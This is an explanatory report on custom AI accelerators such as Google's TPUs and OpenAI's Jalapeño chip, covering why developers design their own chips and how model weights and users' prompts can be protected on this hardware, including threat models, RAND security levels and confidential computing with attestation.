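# Custom AI Chips and the Protection of Models and Data

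## What is a custom AI accelerator, and what could be stolen from one?

An AI accelerator is a processor built for the arithmetic of AI models, which is mostly multiplying very large tables of numbers. Nvidia and AMD sell accelerators, chiefly graphics processing units (GPUs), on the open market. A custom accelerator is one that a company designs, usually with outside help, mainly for its own models or cloud. Google has designed its own, called Tensor Processing Units (TPUs), for more than a decade. Its chief technologist, Vahdat (2026), writes in *Introducing TPU 8tx and TPU 8i Max* that the first TPUs met internal needs such as voice recognition and translation. OpenAI (2026) unveiled its first chip, Jalapeño, in June 2026. In August, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, confirmed that it was hiring its own chip team.

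While an accelerator runs a model, it holds both the model and whatever users have typed into it, and both are worth stealing. How a chip designer can protect them depends on where they are at each moment and who can access them there.

### Weights, training and inference

A large language model consists of a very long list of numbers, called weights, and a much shorter program that combines them with a user's text. During training, the developer sets the weights by feeding text through the model, measuring how badly the model predicted it, adjusting the weights a little, and repeating this over an enormous amount of text. During inference, which comes after training, the weights stay fixed and the model produces answers.

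Training needs raw computing power across thousands of chips, while inference needs quick responses and plenty of memory, as Techzine's *Google presents TPU 8t and TPU 8i chips; splits training and inference* (2026) explains. Google's 2026 generation has a chip for each, TPU 8t for training and TPU 8i for inference, though Vahdat notes in *Our eighth generation TPUs* that both can run various workloads.

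Anyone who copies a model's weights avoids the cost of training it. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), the American research organisation RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It estimates that running a stolen model costs half a cent or less per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). These models and prices are old, but this gap is what makes weights attractive to a thief. The thief also needs the architecture, the plan of how the model's layers fit together, but RAND thinks the structure of the weights might reveal it.

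### The accelerator and the machines around it

An accelerator's compute cores are on the same piece of silicon as a small amount of very fast memory (SRAM). Stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is slower but far larger, sit beside that silicon in the same package. According to Tom's Hardware's *Inside Google's TPU V8 strategy, delivering two chips for two crucial tasks*, the TPU 8i has 384 megabytes of SRAM and 288 gigabytes of HBM, while the 8t has 128 megabytes of SRAM and 216 gigabytes of HBM.

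Each accelerator depends on a host, an ordinary server with its own processor, operating system and drivers, which loads the model, supplies the input and collects the output. Because a large model does not fit on a single chip, fast links join many accelerators into one machine. Google's biggest 8t unit links 9,600 chips, with two petabytes of HBM in total.

The host also matters for secrecy. In November 2026 Google announced TPU 8tx, a system for confidential inference. Judging by the specifications in Tom's Hardware's *Google adds two new specialized chips for AI agents and security*, it uses the same silicon as the 8t. It has an AMD EPYC host processor instead of Google's own Arm-based Axion, and a different network layout.

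### What "custom" means in practice

None of these AI developers makes a chip entirely on its own. For Jalapeño, OpenAI set the architecture, which specifies how much computing, memory and networking the chip should have and how data should move between them. Broadcom, an American chip company, turned that architecture into a physical layout of transistors and wires, a step called silicon implementation, and supplied the networking. Celestica contributes the boards and racks. The Taiwanese contract manufacturer TSMC reportedly fabricates the chip (HotHardware, *OpenAI And Broadcom Reveal Jalapeño AI Chip To Bring The Heat*).

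Google works in much the same way. Broadcom was its only silicon partner for TPUs from 2015 until the Taiwanese designer MediaTek joined for the eighth generation, and TSMC makes the chips. According to heise online's *Google introduces two TPUs as alternatives to Nvidia's AI accelerators* (2026), Broadcom is involved in the accelerators of all the largest cloud companies. So several outside firms handle the design or the finished chips before the AI company switches them on.

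A custom chip can be used by companies other than its developer and can run more than one model. Vahdat counts nearly 100 TPU customers, some of whom now put TPUs in their own data centres, and OpenAI describes Jalapeño as able to run any large language model. AI developers also continue to buy other companies' chips, even as they design their own. OpenAI still relies on Nvidia for training, and Anthropic told reporters that it would keep using technology from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD, according to NDTV's *Anthropic To Build In-House Chip Design Team For Claude, Hire Engineers*. One company's weights can therefore be on several makes of hardware at once, and a custom chip can protect only the copies that run on it.

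The table below lists the main programmes. IBM's *The great AI chip rush* names Microsoft and Meta among the companies building their own chips. The Meta date comes from Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Confirms It Is Building An In-House Chip Team For Claude* (2026), which gives it as a report, not as Meta's own announcement. Huawei is a borderline case because it sells its accelerators as well as using them itself.

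| Programme | Chips | Main use | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google TPU | Eighth generation: 8t, 8i, 8tx, 8i Max | Training (8t); inference (8i); confidential inference (8tx); long-context agent work (8i Max) | Earlier generations in use; all four new systems "coming soon" in November |
| Amazon | Trainium, with Inferentia beside it | Training; inference | In use in Amazon's cloud |
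| Microsoft | Maia family | AI services in Microsoft's cloud | Development continues |
| Meta | MTIA | Meta's own services | Next chip reportedly due to enter production in September |
| OpenAI | Jalapeño | Inference | Samples in the lab in June; first deployment planned by the end of the year |
| Anthropic | None named yet | Claude | Team hiring since August; no timeline |
| Huawei | Ascend | Training and inference | In use in Huawei's cloud and on sale to others |

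### The path of the weights

Between the end of training and a user's answer, the weights pass through a chain of places, and encryption covers only some of them.

1. **Storage.** A finished model is a set of files on storage servers. Encryption is routine here. RAND expects at least a best effort at it even from organisations that defend only against amateurs.
2. **The network to the host.** RAND asks for encryption on this stretch from its second level of security upwards.
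3. **The host's memory.** The host normally decrypts the files in order to load them. The weights then lie unencrypted in its main memory, within reach of the operating system and of anyone who controls it.
4. **The connection from host to accelerator.** Unless the system has special protection, the weights cross it unencrypted.
5. **The accelerator's memory and cores.** The cores can only multiply numbers in plain form, so the weights must be readable at least there. Ordinarily they are readable in HBM as well.
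6. **The links between accelerators.** These carry intermediate results during inference. In training they also carry the corrections to the weights, and sometimes the weights themselves.

During training, developers also regularly save the partially trained weights from the accelerator back to storage, so that they don't lose weeks of work in a crash. Each save creates another copy that needs protection.

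Security researchers disagree somewhat about which parts of this chain to trust. Xuan, Xuan and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Secure and Efficient DNN Accelerators via Hardware-Software Co-Design*, trust everything on the chip and nothing outside it. They assume that an attacker can read, alter or replay whatever passes through external memory and buses, so they would encrypt all of it, and much of their paper deals with the overhead of doing so at full speed. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a draft standard for defence against the strongest states, accept that data sit unencrypted in the cores and in accelerator memory during computation, but ask for physical tamper protection around both. The difference matters in practice because accelerator memory holds nearly all of the weights.

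A little arithmetic shows why. Take a model with one trillion weights, and let each weight occupy one byte:

1,000,000,000,000 weights × 1 byte = 1,000,000,000,000 bytes = 1 terabyte

At two bytes per weight, also a common format, the same model takes two terabytes. The one-terabyte version needs at least four TPU 8i chips (1,000 ÷ 288 ≈ 3.5) or five 8t chips (1,000 ÷ 216 ≈ 4.6) just to hold the weights, without counting the room needed for users' conversations. Holding it in the SRAM beside the cores would take about 2,600 8i chips, so the cores repeatedly fetch weights from HBM instead. Someone who could read one chip's HBM would get only a fraction of the model.

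Size also affects how fast a thief can get the weights out. RAND counts it in the defender's favour, since copying terabytes is easier to notice or block than copying a small file. How much it helps depends on the exit. Each TPU 8t has 400 gigabits per second of bandwidth to the wider data-centre network, according to ITPro's *Google Cloud announces eighth-generation TPUs, boasting AI training and inference leaps* (2026), and at that rate a terabyte leaves the chip in 20 seconds. Over a one-gigabit internet line the same copy takes a little over two hours. If hardware capped the outgoing traffic at one megabyte per second, it would take more than eleven days. (A terabyte also fits on a drive that fits in a pocket, so a cap on the network does nothing about a person who can plug one in.)

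### Prompts and training data

A user's prompt normally travels encrypted from the user's device to the provider's front-end servers, which decrypt it and send it to a host. The host turns the prompt into tokens and passes them to the accelerator. The accelerator keeps the data it computes from the conversation in HBM, or in SRAM where it fits, and the answer returns along the same route. The prompt is therefore readable on several ordinary servers as well as on the accelerator. If the provider logs conversations, a copy stays in storage long after the accelerator has finished processing the prompt.

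Prompts are too small for a cap on outgoing data to protect them. A thousand-word prompt takes up about six kilobytes, so the cap of one megabyte per second that would delay the theft of a model's weights by eleven days would let through more than 160 such prompts every second. An attacker may want only one, if it contains a merger plan or a medical history.

Training data is mostly kept off the accelerators, on the storage and preprocessing systems where developers collect, clean and sort it. The accelerators receive it in batches and overwrite each batch after using it. RAND repeats a rumour that GPT-4's training data came to more than ten terabytes. It also notes that much training data comes from public websites or commercial sellers, so the AI company never had exclusive control of it. The sensitive part is the data that only the company holds, such as its users' conversations or a hospital's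 records. A thief who wants that data has little reason to attack an accelerator, which holds it briefly and in pieces, when the complete set is on a storage server. Stealing weights from the chip can still expose some training data, because models memorise some passages of their training text, and these can be extracted from the weights.

Some valuable things can be taken without attacking the chip. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) covers the know-how for improving models, which is spread across code, documents and people's memories. People can pass some of it on in a short conversation. A rival can also copy a model's abilities without taking its weights, by training another model on its answers (distillation).

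### Who the attackers are

Attackers differ in where they stand in relation to the machine, and a protection that stops one may do nothing against another.

- A **remote intruder** comes in over the network, through a software flaw or a stolen password. The usual prize is control of the host, with everything in its memory.
- An **insider** works for the AI company and already has permission to use some of its systems. Encryption helps little if the insider's own tools decrypt the weights.
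- A **cloud operator** runs the hosts on which somebody else's model or data sits. Its administrators can ordinarily read a host's memory. For Gemini, Google is developer and operator at once; for Claude in Amazon's cloud, the two are different companies.
- A **person with physical access**, perhaps a technician or a burglar, can attach a probe to a connection or carry off a circuit board. Where TPUs stand in a customer's own building, the people near them are the customer's staff.
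- A **state intelligence service** can occupy any of these positions. It can bribe the technician, break into the host, or tamper with parts before they arrive.

RAND ranks attackers in another way, by their resources. Its five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each describe a system that can probably withstand a certain class of operation:

- **SL1** withstands amateurs, including experienced hackers who attack at random and hope for a hit.
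- **SL2** withstands most professional opportunists, such as skilled individuals, or capable groups that make only a moderate effort. Insiders fall outside this level, and RAND names them as one of the biggest risks for a system that stops here.
- **SL3** withstands cybercrime syndicates and insiders, along with industrial spies and well-funded terrorist organisations.
- **SL4** withstands most standard operations by the leading state-backed groups and intelligence agencies, of the kind that the top countries can mount more than 100 times a year.
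- **SL5** withstands the operations to which the most capable institutions in the world give top priority. Thiergart and colleagues put a size on this: the equivalent of 1,000 people, with expertise years ahead of anything public, working for years on a budget of up to $1 billion.

The levels describe an organisation's whole system, including its guards, passwords and staff vetting, so it makes little sense to call a chip "SL4". RAND also lists hardware measures, including a root of trust (a small protected circuit that checks the first code a machine runs) at SL1. It adds confidential computing, which protects data during processing, only at SL4 and only "when available".

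The scale is based more on judgement than on measurement. RAND drew on published sources and interviews with 32 experts, who agreed much more about what weak attackers can do than about what states can do. RAND offers its lists of measures as guidance and says they are not a complete standard.

AI companies do not publish the security level they have reached. The speaker in *Security*, an undated talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, estimated that most leading developers were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, with perhaps a few starting on parts of SL4.

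## Why do AI developers design their own chips?

AI developers say they design their own chips mainly to save money and because chips are scarce. They also want hardware that fits their models, a stronger position when they negotiate with Nvidia, and influence over the design of the next chip. These motives matter for secrecy because protecting data inside a chip usually makes the chip slower, more expensive or slower to design. A company that builds a chip to save money therefore has a reason to spend less on protection.

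### Cost per token and per watt

Each token a model produces costs its developer some electricity and a small share of the hardware's price. When a developer buys an accelerator from Nvidia, that price includes Nvidia's profit. With a custom chip, the developer instead pays the profit of a design partner such as Broadcom. *OpenAI Jalapeño* (Shan, Xie and Nanos, 2026) describes that profit as lower than Nvidia's but still high.

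Electricity also limits how much computing a developer can run. A data centre has a fixed connection to the grid, and enlarging it usually takes longer than installing more chips. Shan and colleagues, writing for the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis, say that OpenAI is currently short of power rather than money or floor space. With a fixed supply of power, a chip that does 50% more work per watt produces 50% more tokens to sell. This is why the industry measures large chip orders in gigawatts (one gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor).

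Amazon makes the same case for its own chips. In December 2025, it launched its Trainium3 system, promising more than four times the computing power of the previous generation, four times the energy efficiency and nearly four times the memory bandwidth, according to Fortune's *Anthropic plows toward an IPO* (2025). Those figures compare Trainium3 only with Amazon's earlier system, so they don't show whether it is cheaper to run than an Nvidia chip of the same year.

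How much a developer can save also depends on what it uses its chips for. Most of the new custom chips are for inference, which SiliconANGLE's *Confirming rumors, Anthropic reveals plan to develop custom chip* (2026) describes as often the largest infrastructure expense of an AI provider. Anthropic's spending looks different in its S-1, the prospectus a company files before selling shares in the United States, which it published in October 2026. From this filing, Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* calculates that Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing in the first half of the year, of which only $2.38 billion, or 27%, went on serving paying customers. At least $5.93 billion went on training, research and internal use. Some of that is also inference, since Anthropic's staff use Claude, so 27% understates what an inference chip could take over,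 though nobody outside the company knows by how much.

### OpenAI's Jalapeño

Jalapeño is the best-documented of the new chips. On 13 October, after about a year of rumours about a deal, OpenAI (2025) announced that it and Broadcom would deploy 10 gigawatts of accelerators designed by OpenAI. The companies had signed a term sheet (an outline of a deal that usually precedes the binding contract) for the racks. Installation was to start in the second half of 2026 and finish by the end of 2029.

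At the launch on 24 June 2026, OpenAI had engineering samples running in its lab at the speed and power planned for production. They ran models including GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark, a coding model. The company promised "substantially better" performance per watt than the best existing chips but gave no figure. It also promised a first deployment by the end of the year.

OpenAI published the numbers on 25 August in *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026). It ran three open-weight models on InferenceX, a public SemiAnalysis benchmark that measures the whole process of serving a request. Each test request had about 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output. OpenAI divided the amount of work by each chip's rated power: 700 watts for Jalapeño, 1,200 for Nvidia's GB200 and 1,400 for its GB300.

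| Model | Nvidia system | Peak tokens per second per kilowatt, Jalapeño against Nvidia | Ratio | Shortest time for a full response, Jalapeño against Nvidia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | GB200 | 85,448 against 44,960 | 1.9 | 1.03 s against 1.80 s |
| DeepSeek R1 | GB300 | 19,641 against 11,781 | 1.7 | 1.65 s against 5.99 s |
| Kimi K2.5 | GB300 | 18,195 against 11,862 | 1.5 | 1.56 s against 5.31 s |

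The comparison depends on the unit used. Multiplying each figure by the chip's rated power gives the work done per chip. By that measure, Jalapeño still beats the GB200 by about 11% on GPT-OSS, but the GB300 does about 20% more work than Jalapeño on DeepSeek R1 and 30% more on Kimi K2.5. Nvidia's chips of this generation are also bigger, with two large pieces of computing silicon in one package where Jalapeño has one. OpenAI argues that work per unit of power is the more useful measure, which is true for a company that is short of power.

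The chip's rating also leaves out the machinery around it. A Jalapeño rack holds 128 chips, and a second rack beside it holds the hosts, which have AMD EPYC processors. Shan and colleagues put the power draw of the pair at roughly 160 kilowatts:

160 kilowatts ÷ 128 chips = 1.25 kilowatts per chip

That is nearly twice the 700 watts in OpenAI's comparison. Nvidia's systems also have hosts, switches and fans, so the higher figure doesn't by itself erase Jalapeño's advantage. Shan and colleagues also compared the systems by the total power that a data centre draws for them, and Jalapeño did better by that measure too.

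The closest thing to an outside check of OpenAI's chip came from visitors the company invited to its lab. They watched the benchmark runs and confirmed that the models scored as well on a set of mathematics questions as they do on Nvidia chips. The scores matter because a chip can gain speed by computing less accurately. But OpenAI supplied all the numbers, and the visitors did not run the full benchmark suite. They had also seen no results from their preferred test, AgentX, which puts more strain on the memory and software by having a model work through long tasks in many steps.

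They also call the comparison with Nvidia's Blackwell generation (the GB200 and GB300) somewhat unfair. Jalapeño uses HBM4, the newest type of high-bandwidth memory, as does Nvidia's next generation, Vera Rubin, which was starting to reach customers in August. OpenAI did not test against Vera Rubin, as Avcıoğlu (2026) also points out in *OpenAI says its 1st custom AI chip surpasses Nvidia systems*. Shan and colleagues therefore compared the two themselves, using figures published in July by Nvidia and the cloud company CoreWeave. Jalapeño produced more tokens per megawatt than Vera Rubin and about the same number per dollar of total cost.

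Jalapeño reached that result without speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large one checks them together. The Rubin figures include this technique, which Shan and colleagues estimate cuts the cost per token by a factor of three to five, so Jalapeño probably has more to gain. However, Rubin's figures come from early samples and will improve too. OpenAI's first chip seems competitive with the best chip on the market, but how far ahead it is will remain unclear until someone outside OpenAI can run one.

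### Nine months or sixteen?

OpenAI says it took Jalapeño from initial design to tape-out, when designers send the finished plans to the factory, in nine months. It believes this is the fastest development of any advanced chip of its kind. Shan and colleagues count about 16 months, from the hiring of the first team members in mid-2024 to tape-out in November 2025.

The two counts can both be right because they start at different points. Nine months before November 2025 is February 2025, so OpenAI's count would leave out roughly the first seven months, when it was hiring and presumably deciding what to build. This doesn't fully explain the difference, since Shan and colleagues also date the start of design work to mid-2024. The team may be older still, as Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI might be building its own chip* (2025) reports that OpenAI has been growing a small silicon group since at least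 mid-2023.

In a summary line at the top of the June announcement, OpenAI also shortened the claim to "from design to production in nine months", which is a much bigger claim. Samples came back from the factory in 2026. According to Shan and colleagues, production will rise gradually over 2027, with most of the output late in the year. Even this project, which everyone agrees was quick, will therefore take more than three years from the first hiring to chips in quantity.

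As of early December 2026, OpenAI does not appear to have announced that any Jalapeño system is serving users. In August it expected to have a limited number in place in 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* (2026). On 1 December The Information reported that OpenAI was in talks to install about 300 megawatts of the chips in a data centre that it will lease from SoftBank-backed SB Energy. CNA's *OpenAI eyes SB Energy data center for 'Jalapeno' AI chips* adds that Reuters could not verify the report and that SB Energy was still discussing loans for the building. The 300 megawatts would be 3% of the 10 gigawatts in the Broadcom agreement. OpenAI will keep the chip for its own use for now, though Roach (2026), in *OpenAI's custom Jalapeno AI inference ASIC is for OpenAI’s internal use*, reports that it has not ruled out a wider release.

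### Fitting the chip to the model

A general-purpose chip can't fit every model exactly. SiliconANGLE gives the example of an accelerator with slightly more or slightly less memory than a model needs. If it has more, the developer has paid for memory it doesn't use, and if it has less, the developer has to spread the model over more chips. A company that designs the chip and the model together can avoid both problems. OpenAI gave this as its main reason for designing its own chips in 2025, when it spoke of building what it had learned from its models "directly into the hardware".

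When OpenAI designed Jalapeño, for example, it focused on moving less data during inference. Inference has two phases. The accelerator first processes the whole prompt at once, which takes a lot of arithmetic. It then generates the answer token by token, which takes little arithmetic but requires repeatedly fetching the weights from memory, so a fast chip spends much of this phase waiting for data. In Jalapeño, each group of cores has its own slice of the HBM close by, and programmers can decide exactly where to put the weights and the stored data of each conversation.

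This design helps any developer's large language models, and Shan and colleagues dispute press reports that the chip is especially suited to OpenAI's own. OpenAI says the chip's lead grew in internal tests on its most advanced models, but it has published no figures for them. The published evidence suggests that the chip suits language models in general, and Nvidia could also design chips for them.

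Developers have good reason not to fit a chip too closely to today's models, because models change faster than chips do. A chip begun in 2024 will mostly run models from 2027 onwards. OpenAI decided against using separate groups of chips for the two phases of inference, although separating the phases speeds up Nvidia's and AMD's hardware. It did so because the balance between long prompts and long answers keeps shifting, which would often leave one group idle.

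A developer that designs its own chip also needs software to run its models on it. Nvidia's customers get CUDA, a programming platform that nearly all AI software supports. OpenAI reports that its engineers, with the help of its coding models, got three models with public weights running fast on Jalapeño within two months, though none of them had been part of the original production plan. Given that result, Tom's Hardware's 2025 view that CUDA was the part of Nvidia's offer no challenger could match now looks too strong. OpenAI's engineers still have to write new code for each new family of models. This takes less work than it used to, but a buyer of Nvidia chips gets much of that code with the hardware.

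### Scarce supply

Anthropic's plans are the clearest example of the supply motive. On 5 August 2026 the company confirmed that it was building a team to design custom chips, four months after Reuters reported that it was considering the idea. Reuters, in an account carried by NDTV, presented the decision as a response to the chip shortage. Anthropic said it aimed to design chips and models together so that Claude runs faster and more efficiently at the scale customers need. It called custom chips the latest step in a strategy that keeps its four current suppliers (Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD), and it did not say who would manufacture the chip.

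The prospectus supports the talk of a shortage. In a passage quoted by Tom's Hardware, Anthropic says it has "consistently operated in a compute-constrained environment", with more customer demand than it can serve. Its chip project won't relieve the shortage soon. In November the team had 15 people and was using Claude for part of the design work, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discusses Claude’s Role in Its Custom Chip Engineering* (2026). If the work took as long as OpenAI's, a team that started in August 2026 would have chips in quantity at the end of 2029.

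There is also a more basic difficulty with the supply motive. A custom chip adds to the world's supply only if somebody has spare capacity to make it, and three steps in its manufacture are scarce:

- **Fabrication.** TSMC makes Jalapeño's main piece of silicon with the same generation of its process, and at about the same size, as Nvidia's Rubin.
- **Packaging.** TSMC's method for mounting the memory stacks beside the silicon is called CoWoS, and Jalapeño uses it, as do Nvidia's chips.
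- **Memory.** Only a few companies make HBM. Shan and colleagues think that Samsung supplies it for Jalapeño.

A developer that designs its own chips no longer has to wait for Nvidia's, but it still has to wait for capacity at the same factories. Nvidia reserves much of the chip-packaging capacity and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in advance, which makes it harder for competitors to expand, according to CNews' *Владычеству Nvidia на рынке чипов грозит крах* (2026). Tom's Hardware reported in 2025 that neither OpenAI nor Broadcom has any control over packaging or HBM supply.

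A developer that designs its own chip may even get less computing out of each unit of factory capacity. The revised version of Jalapeño, now in production at TSMC, can do 13.4 thousand trillion operations per second on its one large piece of silicon. Rubin can do 17.5 thousand trillion on a piece of similar size, so Jalapeño reaches about 77% of Rubin's peak. Jalapeño also uses less power, 700 watts against 900 to 1,150 for the Rubin piece. Peak arithmetic is only a rough guide to real speed, particularly for a chip whose designers cared more about memory. But OpenAI plainly designed Jalapeño for conditions in which power is the main constraint, and the design looks less attractive where silicon is scarcer than power.

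Custom chips can still help a company's own supply. Broadcom is a large customer of TSMC with its own allocation, and a developer that buys from both Broadcom and Nvidia doesn't depend on how Nvidia divides its output among customers. Using a manufacturer other than TSMC would help more, because an earthquake or a blockade of Taiwan would stop production of Nvidia's chips, Google's chips and Jalapeño together. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that Anthropic counts its reliance on TSMC and on Taiwan among its main business risks. Anthropic has held talks with Samsung, which also manufactures chips for other companies, but Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic is in talks with Samsung to manufacture a custom AI chip*, described them in July as early, with no commitment to a design.

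### Bargaining power and control of the roadmap

Journalists nearly always list less dependence on Nvidia among the reasons for a custom chip, as Axios does in *OpenAI fires up "Jalapeño," its first homegrown AI chip* (2026). The companies still need Nvidia's goodwill, so they put it more politely. Friar (2026), OpenAI's chief financial officer, comes closest to saying so directly in *The full stack behind abundant intelligence*. She writes that keeping "credible choice" among suppliers lets the company "maintain pricing discipline as market conditions change", and she presents Jalapeño as OpenAI's own credible alternative alongside the chips it buys.

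Custom chips can strengthen OpenAI's bargaining position even if it never installs many of them. A buyer that can move its work elsewhere can refuse a high price, and the seller knows this. Patrick Moorhead, an analyst quoted by CNews, expects Anthropic to have this kind of leverage, since it can shift work among four makes of chip. He thinks the main threat to Nvidia is to its power to set prices, but adds that moving work between chips remains hard, especially in training.

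Anthropic's example also weakens the case for designing a custom chip. The company gained this flexibility by writing software for other companies' accelerators, over several years and at considerable expense, before it had designed any chip itself. A custom chip adds an alternative that no rival sells and whose cost the developer knows firsthand. These advantages have some value, but going from one supplier to four probably brought most of the benefit.

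A developer that switches from Nvidia to a Broadcom design depends on Broadcom instead, and must bargain with a company that is also its competitors' partner. Broadcom works with Google, OpenAI and Meta on their chips, and The Daily Upside's *Broadcom Emerges as Anthropic IPO’s Big Winner* reports that Anthropic has signed five-year equipment leases with it worth $161 billion. Anthropic accounts for about half of the 32 gigawatts of computing hardware that Broadcom expects to sell through the start of 2028.

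A developer that designs its own chips can decide what the next one should be good at without waiting for Nvidia to agree. OpenAI has a second generation far along in development and a third in planning. Amazon was already working on Trainium4 when it launched Trainium3. A revision of Jalapeño that followed the first samples does about 25% more work per watt, according to Shan and colleagues.

The timing is harder to control. In 2025 The Information reported that OpenAI wanted more computing power than Broadcom could deliver, and wanted it sooner, and that an internal target had slipped from the second quarter of 2026 to the third at the earliest. OpenAI has since settled on the end of 2026.

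### The cloud companies and China

Google, Amazon and Microsoft run clouds, so their custom chips serve paying customers as well as their own products. This spreads the cost of a design over more users. It also lets each company rent out chips that competing clouds don't have. Google has gone furthest, supplying its TPUs even to Anthropic, whose models compete with Google's Gemini. Meta has no comparable cloud business and builds chips mainly for its own services. Fortune describes the programmes of Amazon, Google and Microsoft as a hedge against Nvidia's dominance.

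AI developers have had uneven success with their own chips. Shan and colleagues say that Microsoft's and Meta's AI chips have not succeeded, although both companies have been developing them for much longer than OpenAI. Some of both companies' chips are in use, so this is a judgement about scale. Money and patience were evidently not enough for either company, which is a useful corrective to Jalapeño's story.

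Chinese developers have a stronger supply motive than any of these. US export controls have restricted the sale of the most advanced accelerators to China since October 2022, so a domestic chip can be worthwhile even if each token costs more on it. The controls also limit Chinese designers' access to TSMC's best processes and to the newest HBM. Manufacturing therefore constrains Huawei's Ascend chips more than design does.

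### When does a design pay for itself?

A simple calculation shows why so many companies try. Designing an advanced AI chip costs roughly half a billion dollars, according to industry sources in the report that NDTV carried. The price of a gigawatt of bought accelerators is harder to pin down, since large buyers negotiate in private. Take $35 billion as an assumption. The design then pays for itself on a single gigawatt if the custom chips are cheaper by

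$0.5 billion ÷ $35 billion ≈ 0.014, or 1.4%.

The conclusion doesn't depend much on the assumed price. The necessary saving is 2.5% at $20 billion per gigawatt and 1% at $50 billion. It falls to 0.14% over the 10 gigawatts in OpenAI's agreement with Broadcom. Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on computing (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*), and half a billion is less than a thousandth of that. A small developer may not be able to afford the same sum.

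But the calculation leaves out the larger risks.

A developer that designs its own chip also has to write software for it. OpenAI's team started from scratch and writes some of its programs for the Jalapeño chip by hand, each up to 3,000 lines long. It has to keep doing this for as long as it uses the chip.

**Failed designs** cost as much as successful ones. If only one design in three reaches mass production, the savings from that one must cover $1.5 billion, and the saving needed on one gigawatt rises to 4.3%.

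**Delay** is probably the most expensive risk. If accelerators last five years, a gigawatt of them provides $35 billion worth of computing, or about $580 million a month. If the custom chips arrive a month late and the developer can't find others to fill the gap, it loses computing worth more than the whole design cost. This is one reason developers keep buying Nvidia's chips while they wait for their own.

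The saving is also uncertain. It appears to be far above 1.4% when OpenAI's figures are compared with Nvidia's older generation. But Shan and colleagues estimate roughly equal tokens per dollar in a comparison with Vera Rubin, which suggests almost no saving yet, unless speculative decoding brings the improvement they expect. The design cost is small enough for a large developer to risk it despite this uncertainty.

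### Security in the launch statements

None of the reasons so far involves secrecy. In the June announcement of Jalapeño, OpenAI says it wants AI to be faster, more reliable, more affordable and available to more people. The announcement does not mention protecting model weights or users' data. The Broadcom agreement of October 2025 doesn't mention it either, and neither do the August results, which describe the chip's memory, network and software in some detail. Friar mentions safety once, as something the company's growth will pay for.

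Security is also missing from reports of Anthropic's confirmation in August, in which the company cited speed, efficiency and a range of suppliers. The job advertisement that SiliconANGLE describes is for verification, which means checking that a chip does what its designers intended. Careful verification can catch security flaws too, but Anthropic didn't give that as the purpose. Coverage of Trainium3's launch also focuses on performance, although a short news item could easily leave out a security feature that Amazon did announce.

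The chips may still have protections that the launch statements don't mention, because companies write these statements for customers and investors and usually describe security in technical documents, if at all. The omission is better evidence about motive. OpenAI had four occasions in eleven months to explain publicly why it was building a chip, and it had every incentive to list all the advantages. If keeping the weights secret had been among its main reasons, OpenAI would probably have mentioned it.

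Google's November 2026 announcement is the exception, because it made security the selling point by presenting TPU 8tx as a system for confidential inference. The announcement came more than a decade after the first TPU and apparently did not involve a new chip.

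## How can hardware keep weights and data secret while a model runs?

Encrypting stored files and network traffic doesn't protect a model while it runs, because the accelerator's cores need the weights unencrypted. Cryptographic methods can compute on data that stays encrypted throughout, but *When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026) puts their overhead at two to four orders of magnitude. With that overhead, an answer that now takes one second would take between about two minutes and nearly three hours.

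Confidential computing, which Google's TPU 8tx uses, is the practical alternative. The hardware decrypts the weights inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), an isolated area that even the machine's operating system cannot read. It also gives outsiders a signed statement of which program is running there.

Suppose a developer wants to run its one-terabyte model on a cloud company's servers. It encrypts the model, uploads the encrypted files, and leaves the key with a key service, a separate system that releases keys only under set conditions. An administrator at the cloud company, who controls the host's operating system, disks and network, wants to steal the model. The administrator can copy all the encrypted files before anything runs, but they are useless without the key. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper by the security company Pattern Labs and Claude's developer,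 Anthropic, warns that a thief could store the files until the key leaks or someone breaks the cipher.

### Identity and start-up

Protection starts with the accelerator's root of trust, which holds a secret signing key unique to the chip. The chip signs statements with this key but never outputs it. The manufacturer issues a certificate for the matching public key, so anyone who trusts the manufacturer can tell a genuine chip's signature from a forgery. At this stage a thief can read the certificate and the public key, but neither is secret.

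When the machine is switched on, each piece of software loads the next one: firmware, then an operating system, then the program that runs the model. Secure boot refuses to load any piece that lacks an approved signature. Measured boot keeps a record of what was loaded. It calculates a hash of each piece (a short fingerprint that changes if even one bit of the software changes) and mixes it into a running value:

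new value = hash(old value, hash of the next piece)

The final value, called the measurement, depends on every piece and on the order in which the pieces load. A program that loads later cannot remove the trace of an altered one that loaded earlier.

A machine can run in confidential mode without some of these checks. Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026) ran the tests in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* with Secure Boot switched off, so they make no claim about how secure their set-up was.

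The program that will run in the TEE is normally not secret, so the thief can read it. The thief can also try to replace it, but a replacement would produce a different measurement.

### The challenge and the key

The server now has to convince the key service that it is genuine and is running the approved program. The exchange goes roughly like this:

1. The program in the TEE creates a new pair of keys. It keeps the private one and asks the key service for the model's key.
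2. The key service sends back a challenge, a random number that it uses only once.
3. The hardware signs a statement containing the challenge, the measurement and the new public key. This signed statement is the attestation.
4. The key service checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate and the measurement against the one the developer approved. It also checks that the challenge is the one it has just sent.
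5. If everything matches, the key service encrypts the model's key with the new public key and sends it. Only the program in the TEE has the private key that opens it.

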